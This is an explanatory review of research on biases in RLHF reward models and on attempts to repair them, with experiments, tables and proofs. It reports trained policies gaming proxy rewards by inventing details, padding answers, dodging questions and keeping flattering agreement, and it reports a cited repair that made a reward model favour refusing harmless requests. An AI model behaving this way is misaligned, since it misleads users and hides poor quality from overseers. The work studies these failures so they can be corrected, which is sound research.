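| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

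The search also produced a more worrying hypothesis, that when users ask about events that never happened, the reward model gives higher scores to responses that quote a named official without a citation. Wang and colleagues then tested invented details in general. Adding them raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, though the judge chose the version with them only 16% of the time. The researchers speculate that rewards like this may be one reason RLHF makes models more convincing.

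Biases can also be specific to one kind of question. The same reward model favoured bold text on a broad mix of prompts, but it favoured lists only when users asked for a how-to guide, so a test on mixed prompts could easily miss the bias towards lists.

Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model to find out what the search misses. The search could detect a planted bias even when random noise nearly hid it, but it worked best when the sampled answers included a fair share with the feature and a fair share without it. It also misses any feature that both the judge and the reward model favor, because its definition of a bias excludes such features.

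*RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for biases in reward models and uses the findings to reduce them. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six likely biases in one reward model, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Further training on data built from these findings improved three reward models on two tests of bias, with little loss of general ability.

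### A separate score for length

An early repair gave length its own place in the reward model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, changed the last layer so that it produces two numbers for each answer, one for quality and one for length. The two numbers together have to predict people's choices. During fitting, the model also minimises

|corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length)

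One training term pushes the quality score towards zero correlation with length and the length score towards perfect correlation. Another keeps the two scores from relying on the same internal features. The developers discard the length score before training the policy.

A rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy at predicting people's preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. GPT-4 and eight college students also judged policies trained on the quality score to be better than policies that were trained on an ordinary reward model and gave responses of similar length. A simple length penalty helped less.

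The quality score still favoured long answers. It matched people's preference 82.4% of the time when they preferred the longer answer, but only 45.4% when they preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs, so these figures imply that the quality score was higher for the longer answer in about 73%. The ordinary reward model gave the longer answer the higher score in about 78%.

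A likely explanation is that the correlation is measured across answers to many prompts, while people compare answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues found this problem in another length correction. It cut the correlation across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average correlation among answers to the same prompt rose from 0.10 to 0.12. The same-prompt correlation matters more because a policy learns from differences between answers to the same prompt.

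### Training pairs for quality and for style

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduce a method called Crome in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. A language model first lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance, rather than those that only make it look good. It then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

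These pairs don't completely separate quality from style, because a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore adds neutral pairs, which it makes by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question. If both answers explain photosynthesis and the new question is about income tax, neither is useful, however long or well formatted. The reward model is trained to treat the two as equally likely to win.

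Before the final training, the researchers keep only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks incorrectly or with low confidence. Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark above, by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. It also picked better answers when choosing from more candidates, where unusual flaws are more likely to appear.

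This method doesn't require anyone to name length, bold text or any other misleading feature. But a reward model could fit the neutral pairs by checking whether an answer is on topic and ignoring style only when the answer is off topic. The benchmark gains suggest that the model also learns, at least partly, to ignore style in relevant answers.

### Recovering the question from the answer

Padding and flattery fit almost any question, so they give little indication of which question an answer responds to. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this to penalise the part of an answer that its prompt doesn't explain.

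The researchers collected four answers to each of 20,000 prompts, three of them from different language models. The answers to a prompt share its subject but vary in style. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to turn each answer into a list of active features, then trained a simple decoder to predict a language model's representation of the prompt from these features. The decoder's error, s, is small when an answer closely reflects the prompt.

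The error then enters the fitting of the reward model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[(r(A) − r(B)) + k(s(A) − s(B))])

Suppose people chose A and A also has the smaller error. The k term is then negative, so the reward model needs a larger gap between r(A) and r(B) to predict the same choice. In theory, the fitted reward is the ordinary reward minus k times the error.

In a test on 300 answers, the decoder's error was smaller for the original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. The decoder couldn't distinguish answers people preferred from those they rejected (48.7%), so it can only supplement human judgements. Adding it to a 9-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. It also led the reward model to choose slightly shorter answers when picking the best of eight, and the length-controlled win rate of the chosen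 answers rose from 48.3% to 49.9%.

Refusals are a problem for this method because a good refusal of a dangerous request may reflect the prompt less closely than a harmful answer does. Lu and colleagues switch the penalty off in extreme cases, about 7% of the training pairs, but accuracy on safety questions still fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. They also warn that an answer can be on topic but false.

Their theory assumes that style is independent of what the prompt asks for. This assumption may fail for how-to guides, where lists are preferred. If how-to questions usually get lists, a list helps the decoder identify the question, so the penalty may treat the list as part of the content.

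### Removing a direction from the model

The repair by Fein and colleagues works on a finished reward model without retraining it. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h, from which its last layer calculates the score. The researchers collect pairs of answers with and without a feature, such as wordy and concise solutions to the same problem. They average h over each group, take the difference between the averages and scale it to length 1. The result, p, is the direction in which the feature moves the representation. They then remove it:

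h′ = h − α(p · h)p

With α at 1, nothing of h is left along p, and the last layer scores what remains.

For a simplified example, suppose h has only two numbers, wordiness and correctness, and the score is half the wordiness plus the correctness. A wordy answer with (4, 3) scores 5 and beats a more correct one with (1, 4), which scores 4.5. When wordiness is removed, the scores become 3 and 4, and the more correct answer wins.

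Real representations are less tidy, but the method worked fairly well for length. This table gives the percentage of maths questions on which each reward model chose a correct solution over a wrong one, before and after the repair:

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Wordy correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
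| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

The repair corrected both the old preference for wordiness and the newer models' bias against it. It helped Skywork-Llama-8B least, though that model led the benchmark. It also showed that DeBERTa was weak at maths, since its apparent skill with wordy solutions disappeared along with the bias.

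The repair reduced the bias against hedging more. The average penalty for hedging a correct answer had been 22.6 percentage points, and after the repair it was between −3.6 and 1.8 points in every model. All five reward models also favoured answers in certain positions in a list of options, and the repair reduced this bias but did not eliminate it.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues added statements of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured how well the reward model's preferred level correlated with correctness. Removing the direction fully raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing half the component in Skywork-Llama-8B left the correlation unchanged. A developer would have to tune the strength of the removal for each model.

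Applying several corrections at once barely changed overall accuracy on RewardBench 2, which fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. In a test where each reward model chose among 64 solutions to a maths problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from DeBERTa, so removing the length bias made little difference to how often the recent models chose a correct solution.

### Biases that resisted correction

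Agreement with the user proved much harder to correct. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model answered correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion. The models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Recent models generally did better than DeBERTa, but AllenAI-Llama-8B still favoured the wrong answer 58% of the time.

Removing the direction for agreement made the reward models less responsive to good suggestions as well as bad ones. On one set of questions, the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B went along with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the model would have been wrong by itself and the user was right, the rate at which it accepted the correction also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. These models represent agreement with a user who is right and agreement with one who is wrong in much the same way, and a direction for agreement doesn't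 capture whether the suggestion is true.

The reward models also favoured the writing styles of particular language models. The correlations were weak, around 0.1 on average, but every reward model gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. A policy that already writes in a favoured style would receive extra reward for it.

Fein and colleagues also class this bias as resistant, but on weaker evidence. In a separate test, they trained a classifier to detect each bias from the model's representation, then removed one direction and tried again. For style, the classifier's discrimination fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, which is close to chance and similar to the result for length.

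### Features that nobody named

The repairs differ in what a developer has to know before starting:

| Repair | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|
| Separate length score (Chen and colleagues) | A named feature that a program can measure |
| Removing a direction (Fein and colleagues) | A named feature, and pairs of answers that differ in it |
| Quality and neutral pairs (Srivastava and colleagues) | A sound list of true quality attributes, and a reliable rewriter |
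| Recovering the prompt (Lu and colleagues) | A good representation of what the prompt asks for, and style that doesn't depend on it |

Methods that require features to be named can handle those features thoroughly and do nothing about others. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers length, paragraphs, overlap, exclamation marks and bold text. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear how well the method works on other features.

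Triple spaces show how a feature escapes. The reward model in which Wang and colleagues found that bias is the same Skywork-Llama-8B that Fein and colleagues repaired. None of the repair's training pairs was about spacing. If spacing moves the representation in a direction q, removing p leaves

q − (p · q)p

When the two directions are at right angles, p · q is zero and all of q remains, so the repaired model would reward extra spaces as much as before. If the directions overlap, the repair happens to remove part of the spacing bias.

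This bias may never matter, because policies hardly ever write triple spaces. But language models already invent details, and a developer who had checked only length, hedging and position would not have found that the reward model gives higher scores to responses with invented details.

Srivastava and colleagues have to name the good features instead of the misleading ones. If their list leaves out candour about uncertainty, for example, the reward model won't learn to reward it from the quality pairs. It could still learn to do so from the original comparisons, but people tended to reject hedged answers in those.

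Automated search can add to the list of named features, and Wang and colleagues recommend it as a routine step in building reward models. Lamparth and colleagues found that correcting one feature can redirect training towards another, so a developer would need to repeat the search after each correction. Each search also needs fresh answers, because the policy's answers change as it trains and the search can identify only features that appear in its samples or variations on them.

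## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

The simplest way to discourage padding is to subtract points for every token a policy writes. This requires no new comparisons or changes to the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy under such a penalty and measured both the length of its answers and the penalty's side effects.

### The experiment

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the one in which Wang and colleagues had found a preference for triple spaces and invented details. For each prompt, the policy wrote four answers of up to 256 tokens, and training made an answer more likely if it scored above the average of the four. The score was

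R = r − λ · n/100

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of tokens in the answer and λ is the strength of the penalty. The researchers set λ to 0, 4 or 8. They trained the policy four times at each setting, with different random seeds and 600 steps per run.

A λ of 8 is a steep penalty. An answer 100 tokens longer than another must score 8 points higher to earn the same reward, and by the usual formula for reward models, an 8-point gap means people should prefer the longer answer more than 99.9% of the time. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compares its own fix with a penalty of only 0.001 per unit of length. That would be 0.1 points per 100 tokens if the unit is a token, though different reward models may score on different scales.

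After training, the models answered 1,000 trivia questions in their own words and stated how likely each answer was to be right. They also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the trivia answers against an answer key.

| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
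| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error (points) | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and someone who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have found nothing wrong. But on trivia questions, the model became less accurate and more confident, and its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty left all three measures about where they had started, so the penalty caused the change.

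The length penalty increased the model's overconfidence mainly by lowering its accuracy. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points without the penalty to 43 points at a λ of 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 extra points, and higher confidence accounts for the other 4.

The size of the effect is uncertain. At a λ of 8, the 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy was 29% to 52%, wide but still below the interval of 53% to 58% without the penalty. At a λ of 4, confidence and accuracy shifted in the same directions as at a λ of 8, but too little to distinguish clearly from chance with four runs. The experiment also used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

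Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to the model dropping hedges, which saves tokens and avoids the penalty for hedging that Fein and colleagues had found in reward models. This is a plausible explanation for the rise in confidence, but the researchers did not measure whether the reward model gave higher scores to the trained policy's more confident answers.

Hedging explains the drop in accuracy less well, because leaving out "I think" does not make an answer wrong. Refusals might account for some of it, since a refusal doesn't match the answer key. The researchers consider this unlikely but did not count refusals, and they cite a paper that found a similar problem. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) applied a similar length penalty to three other models. Their answers still got worse late in training, and the paper identified excessively cautious refusals as the remaining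 problem.

### How removing one reward can release another

Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of failure "reward bias substitution", in which a developer stops rewarding one misleading feature and training then pushes the model harder toward another.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the length and confidence of a starting model's answers each follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is −0.5, because the model tends to hedge and elaborate when it is unsure. The reward model gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5, and the KL penalty's weight, β, is 1.

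Fully optimising the policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(R/β). With Gaussian features and a reward that just adds them up, this moves the averages and leaves the spread alone. The new averages are

shift in averages = covariance matrix × reward weights / β

This is a special case of the Price equation. The shifts are:

| Reward | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
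|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.75 | −0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 0 |
| Weight on length removed | −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 | 1 × 0.5 = +0.5 |

The weight on confidence is 0.5 in both rows. Under the original reward it has no visible effect, because the reward for length exactly cancels it by favouring long, hesitant answers. Once the developer removes the reward for length, nothing offsets the reward for confidence. A reward model can therefore have a bias that doesn't show in the policy until someone fixes a different bias.

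The result depends on the correlation. If it were +0.5, confidence would rise by 1 under the original reward and by only 0.5 after the repair, so removing one bias would also reduce the other. If it were zero, the repair would not affect confidence.

### Sorting the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the repaired reward. They check how true quality changed and whether training shifted any irrelevant feature other than the one the developer was trying to fix.

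| True quality | No other irrelevant feature shifts | Another irrelevant feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the run with a λ of 8 as harmful substitution, using trivia accuracy as a proxy for true quality. If they had used multiple-choice accuracy, the run would have counted as neutral substitution.

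Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the feature carried useful information, as length does when a question needs a thorough answer. A developer can find out which by applying only part of the correction, such as a quarter or a half. If some partial correction gives better answers than no correction, the full one was too strong; otherwise, weakening it won't help.

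### Why a fixed test set cannot distinguish them

Developers usually check a repaired reward model on an audit distribution, a fixed set of answers that the trained policy did not write. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can reliably distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

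The proof changes only the starting model and keeps the reward model, the repair and the audit set the same. In a version with numbers chosen to match the illustration above, the reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, the repair removes length, and β is 1. Removing length then changes each other feature by minus its correlation with length in the starting model's answers.

| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
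|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit results are the same in all four rows because the answers, their scores and their true quality are the same. The outcomes differ because of correlations in the starting models' own answers, which the audit set doesn't contain. Adding more questions, more features or better labels to the set doesn't add those correlations.

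Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. If a developer doubles every score, the reward model still ranks all answers in the same order, but training pushes the policy as hard as if the KL penalty had been halved. Repairs to a reward model usually change the spread of its scores, so the repaired model can push the policy harder or more gently than the original did, even if its ranking accuracy stays the same.

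The audit set can distort the repair, since developers often use it to estimate how much reward to remove. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that fell with length among short answers and rose with it among long ones. The estimated weight on length was −1.40 when the audit set consisted mainly of short answers, and +1.00 when it was centred on answers of average length. Both repairs used the same reward model and starting policy, but the first ended in contaminated success and the second in harmful substitution.

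The proof shows that audit scores cannot guarantee a good outcome, but it does not rule out that they help predict one. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), which the researchers cite, trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of error. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with their performance in best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with their performance in reinforcement learning. These correlations are strong enough that a developer choosing between reward models should consider the scores, but a repair could still easily go wrong.

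There is a partial exception when the audit set consists of the starting model's own answers, because a developer can then reweight them by e^(R/β) to estimate what the trained policy would write. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the starting model rarely wrote. Still, some problems should show up this way, because a proxy can be badly wrong even about the starting model's typical answers, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out.

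### What would be enough

By contrast, tests on the trained policies' answers always identify the right outcome if they measure how true quality and every other irrelevant feature change from the policy trained on the original reward to the one trained on the repaired reward.

The proof takes only a few lines because these quantities define the outcomes. The result is useful in practice for specifying what to measure, but nobody can apply it literally, because that would require a direct measure of true quality and a complete list of irrelevant features.

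### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues looked for these measurements in 30 published works on correcting bias in preference training. None reported enough to show that the correction had worked, and none measured a trained policy's confidence in its answers.

In five of the 30, quality fell in at least one setting. One of these is the balanced data that Singhal and colleagues used to remove the link between length and preference. It had helped on technical questions, but on the RLCD dataset the resulting policy won only 44% of its comparisons with an ordinary policy. Another is the length penalty that *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) added to training. In one setting, the win rate of the model's summaries fell from about 56% to about 45%. The paper calls the drop statistically insignificant, while Lamparth's team estimates that it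 was significant.

Twelve works reported better answers after training but gave too little information about the answers' other features. Srivastava and colleagues reported more than most, because they also measured length and refusals for Crome, their method that trains on pairs for quality and for style. When their reward model chose among several answers, refusals of harmless requests were 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more common than when an ordinary reward model chose.

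For the remaining 13, the evidence did not isolate the repair's effect on a policy's quality. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, one of the 13, reported that its repaired reward model had a correlation of 0.468 with length, the lowest of the methods it compared, and that its policies did well on several benchmarks. According to the survey, these results do not separate the removal of bias from general improvement at the tasks.

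*Patterning in Practice* (2026), also in this group, describes a repair that backfired in the reward model itself. The repair gave less weight to some training comparisons to reduce the model's reliance on style, but accuracy on one set of easy safety questions then fell by 44 points. The paper attributes this to comparisons in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. With less weight on those, the reward model began to favour refusing harmless requests.

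The survey does not show that most repairs fail. Most of these works appeared before anyone had proposed the standard, and a repair can succeed without the measurements that would prove it. The lack of data on confidence is more worrying, because there was already good evidence that reward models penalise hedging.

### Two repairs under selection

Two of the five negative verdicts come from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each of 512 general instructions and 807 maths problems. Five reward models each picked the best answer to each prompt, before and after they were repaired. One repair removed a direction from the reward model's representation. The other, post-hoc calibration, fitted a smooth curve to scores by length across all prompts and subtracted it from the scores.

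The calibration correction nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length across prompts, but on average it strengthened the correlation among answers to the same prompt. In the last two columns of the results for individual models, a win rate above 50% means that the repaired model's choices were better than the original's, after a correction for length.

| Reward model | Correlation with length on instructions, before and after calibration | The same on maths | Win rate after calibration | Win rate after removing a direction |
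|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 → 0.048 | 0.297 → 0.015 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 0.030 → 0.146 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 0.022 → 0.112 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | −0.005 → 0.134 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | −0.024 → 0.074 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, the four newer models preferred shorter answers to general instructions and longer answers to maths problems. A likely explanation is that the curve mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Hard maths problems tend to get long solutions that are often wrong, so longer solutions score lower across problems. Correcting for that adds points to the longer solutions to every problem, including those where length had hardly mattered.

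The damage was mostly small. On maths, calibration lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9% but changed the other models' accuracy by 0.6 points or less. Removing a direction did better overall, although it produced the worst win rate in the table. The comparison may somewhat favour removing a direction, since Lamparth and Fein had both worked on that method. They also ran calibration at its default strength, although its developers had found that a stronger setting worked best on RewardBench.

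These tests show that a fix can pass the check it was designed for and still make the selected answers worse. Because the tests tracked only length, they can't show whether substitution or overcorrection caused the losses.

### Length and flattery

Length is also linked to whether an answer endorses the user's behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. They used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. A language model labelled whether each answer endorsed the poster's behaviour. Answers that did were 124.5 characters shorter on average than those that did not (95% confidence interval 109 to 140), after allowing for differences between models and posts.

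Disagreeing with someone usually takes some explaining, so a length penalty may favour endorsement even though no one decided to reward it.

However, the link depends on how one measures flattery. The dataset also contains each model's one-word verdict, in reply to a separate question, on whether the author was at fault. Verdicts in the author's favour were not reliably connected with length. In an abstract for the ICML conference, Lamparth and colleagues described a link that reversed direction where human and model judges disagreed, but they did not report this reversal in the full paper.

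The training experiment found no clear effect on flattery either. When a user questioned a correct answer, the model switched to a wrong one 58% of the time without the penalty, 65% at a λ of 4 and 60% at a λ of 8. But the experiment did not test whether the model takes someone's side in a dispute, which is different from giving up a correct answer under pressure.

### What better testing would cost

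Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims to have repaired a reward model should:

- use both the original and the repaired version to train a policy, or at least to pick the best of several answers, and compare the results
- track length, confidence and flattery in those answers, along with their quality
- report how widely the scores are spread before and after the repair
- repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.

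Two starting models, two versions of the reward and four seeds would require 16 training runs, whereas an ordinary benchmark needs only one pass over stored answers. This is affordable for a model with 3 billion parameters, since Lamparth's team used one rented GPU at a time. It could be a serious expense for a leading model, and the developer would have to repeat the test after each further repair.

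Picking the best of several answers takes much less compute than training. The 64 answers to each of 512 instructions total about 33,000, and the researchers could reuse them for all five reward models. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* supports this shortcut by arguing that selection and training can exploit the same flaws in a scorer. But selection can only choose among answers the starting model already writes, so it may miss habits that develop over hundreds of training steps. Nobody has tested whether it would have revealed the overconfidence in this experiment.

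Measuring quality is harder than paying for the runs. The judge has to be independent of the reward, or it will rate highly whatever earns reward, as Mahmoud and colleagues' judges did when they had the training rubric.

### Features that nobody tracked

A developer who follows all of this advice can conclude only that none of the tracked features shifted. Lamparth and colleagues say this too, and their experiment shows why it matters. If they had tracked only length, flattery and multiple-choice accuracy, they would have recorded shorter answers with no loss of quality and no side effects, even though the model got 15 percentage points worse at trivia.

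Developers measure quality with a proxy, such as a benchmark score, so they miss a harmful shift in an untracked feature when the harm affects neither the tracked features nor the benchmark. The length-penalty experiment, for example, did not check for invented details, although the reward model was known to favour them. If developers could measure true quality, they should see it fall, though they would mistake substitution for overcorrection.

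Average confidence can also hide a change that makes a model's confidence misleading. Suppose a model is right half the time and states 90% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. If a repair swapped the two figures, average confidence would stay at 75%, but the model would be more confident when wrong than when right. Discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, would reveal this, so it is worth reporting alongside the average.

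Developers can track more features, but each one adds a chance of a false alarm. With ten unaffected features that vary independently and the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one appears to shift is about 40%. The researchers accept this because they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real substitution.

They also have to decide which features are irrelevant, which can't be determined from preference data. They treat confidence as irrelevant to accuracy, which suits a model that states 84% confidence but is right 41% of the time. In a well-calibrated model, confidence would be useful information, and a change in it might be an improvement.

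## Two reward models that paid for different behaviour, and what audits changed

Two reward models can be equally accurate and still favour different features, so the features a developer should track depend on the reward model. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies against two such reward models and compared the resulting behaviour. They also had a better evaluator check some answers during training, and tested whether frequent mild penalties worked better than rare severe ones.

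### Rent and the capture index

Economists speak of rent-seeking when a firm makes money by winning favours from its regulator instead of producing something useful. Wang and colleagues treat the policy as the firm and the reward model as the regulator. The rent in an answer is the part of its score that true quality doesn't back:

rent = proxy reward − gold reward

The researchers put both rewards on the same scale, in standard deviations of the scores they gave to the starting models' answers. A second measure, the capture index, is the unbacked share of what a policy gains in training:

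capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward)

Suppose training raises the proxy reward by 2 standard deviations and the gold reward by 1.2. Rent has grown by 0.8, and the capture index is 1 − 1.2/2 = 0.4. An index of 0 means the gold reward has risen as much as the proxy reward, an index of 1 means it has not risen, and an index above 1 means it has fallen.

The index averages over the whole run, so it responds slowly when progress stops. If the proxy reward in this example increases by another 0.5 and the gold reward does not change, the index rises only to 0.52, even though none of the new gain is real.

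### Equally accurate reward models

The policies came from two open models, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. Both had first been trained to imitate the same example conversations. The gold reward was the average score from two Skywork reward models with 8 billion parameters each, which Fein and colleagues had tested for biases.

Small models wrote many pairs of answers, and the gold reward picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained two proxy reward models on those choices, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. The Qwen model learned faster, so they gave it 3,000 pairs and the Llama model 20,000. Each then agreed with the gold reward on 79.8% of new pairs.

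Wang and colleagues paired two policies with two reward models and trained each of the four combinations three times, for 600 steps per run. They fixed their hypotheses and measures before each experiment and logged later changes, which left them less room to choose flattering results afterwards.

| Policy | Reward model | Capture index | Final answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 420 |
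| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 847 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 308 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 553 |

Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was therefore not backed by real improvement. The share depended mainly on the policy. Wang and colleagues think the weaker Llama policy was capable of less real improvement. Answers started at about 220 tokens and grew longer in every combination, most with the Llama reward model.

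In one run with the Qwen policy and the Qwen reward model, the gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues, however, saw their gold score fall after its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the KL penalty, because the gold reward dropped further in a trial run with a weaker penalty than in runs with stronger ones. These were single runs, so the explanation is tentative.

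### Invented details and unanswered questions

To find out what the policies had learned, the researchers asked each one 300 questions about studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that don't exist, and 300 ordinary factual questions. The honest answer to a question about something made up is that the policy can't verify it. A Google Gemma 4 model labelled the answers, and a manual check of 50 labels found one borderline mistake.

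| Policy | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, trained on the Qwen reward model | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen, trained on the Llama reward model | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, trained on the Qwen reward model | 30% | 10% | 100% |
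| Llama, trained on the Llama reward model | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Both policies ended up inventing nearly everything when trained with the Qwen reward model and avoiding most questions when trained with the Llama one, so the habit came from the reward model rather than the policy's model family. The Llama reward model changed behaviour far more, because both policies already invented details most of the time before training.

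Both habits resemble what careful people do. Someone who can give exact provisions of a law has usually read it. Policies trained on the Llama reward model typically explained how to find the answer without giving it, and a person who says where to look something up is usually being diligent. Neither reward model could check facts, so both habits worked as sensory traps.

Wang and colleagues sum this up by saying that policies follow prices, where a price is how much higher the reward model scores one behaviour than another. The Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty in the starting models' answers. The Llama reward model did not score them above honest uncertainty in the Qwen policy's answers.

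However, the extra reward for invention doesn't predict every result. In the Llama policy's answers, the Llama reward model also scored invented details 0.56 higher than honest uncertainty, yet training cut invented details from 95% to 30%. One possible reason is that the comparison leaves out a third option, advice on how to look something up, which may have scored higher than both.

The Llama policy's share of correct answers to these questions fell from 35% to 2%. The flat gold reward didn't reflect the size of this drop because the researchers measured that reward on general prompts, which seldom ask such questions.

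### Why equal accuracy hides different preferences

Two reward models that each misjudge a fifth of the pairs can misjudge different pairs. Some of the difference may come from the models they were built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma favour different values, even when the source and amount of preference data are the same.

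Wang and colleagues gave the Qwen model less data than the Llama model to match their accuracy. The training runs also used only one reward model of each kind. Repeating a run three times shows how much the policy's training varies, but not whether another Qwen reward model would also have rewarded invention. The result therefore describes two particular reward models and does not establish a general difference between Qwen and Llama.

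The researchers thought a policy might exploit a reward model from its own family more easily, because the two share their early training. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested something similar about provers and verifiers of the same size. Reward models scored their own family's answers about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but this bonus was there from the start, and policies gained no more unbacked reward from related reward models than from unrelated ones. Among trained policies compared at the same small KL divergence from their starting models, the difference in capture index was 0.002, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.10 to 0.10, so a modest difference in either direction remains possible.

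The amount of training data mattered much more. When reward models picked the best of 64 answers, the average capture index was 0.42 for those trained on 5,000 pairs, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000.

### Flattery without a price

The researchers measured a simple kind of flattery by adding a user's wrong suggestion to the factual questions. Both reward models gave about the same score whether or not the policy adopted the suggestion. The gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower when the policy adopted it, so the reward models greatly overrated flattering answers.

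Flattery didn't grow, though. Before training, a wrong suggestion raised the share of answers that adopted it by 57 points in the Qwen policy and 64 points in the Llama policy. After training, the increase was within 9 points of its starting value in every combination. In Reflection's forecasting equation, the selective advantage of flattery was close to zero. Training spreads a bad habit if the reward model rewards it, but a habit the reward model doesn't detect stays roughly as common as before.

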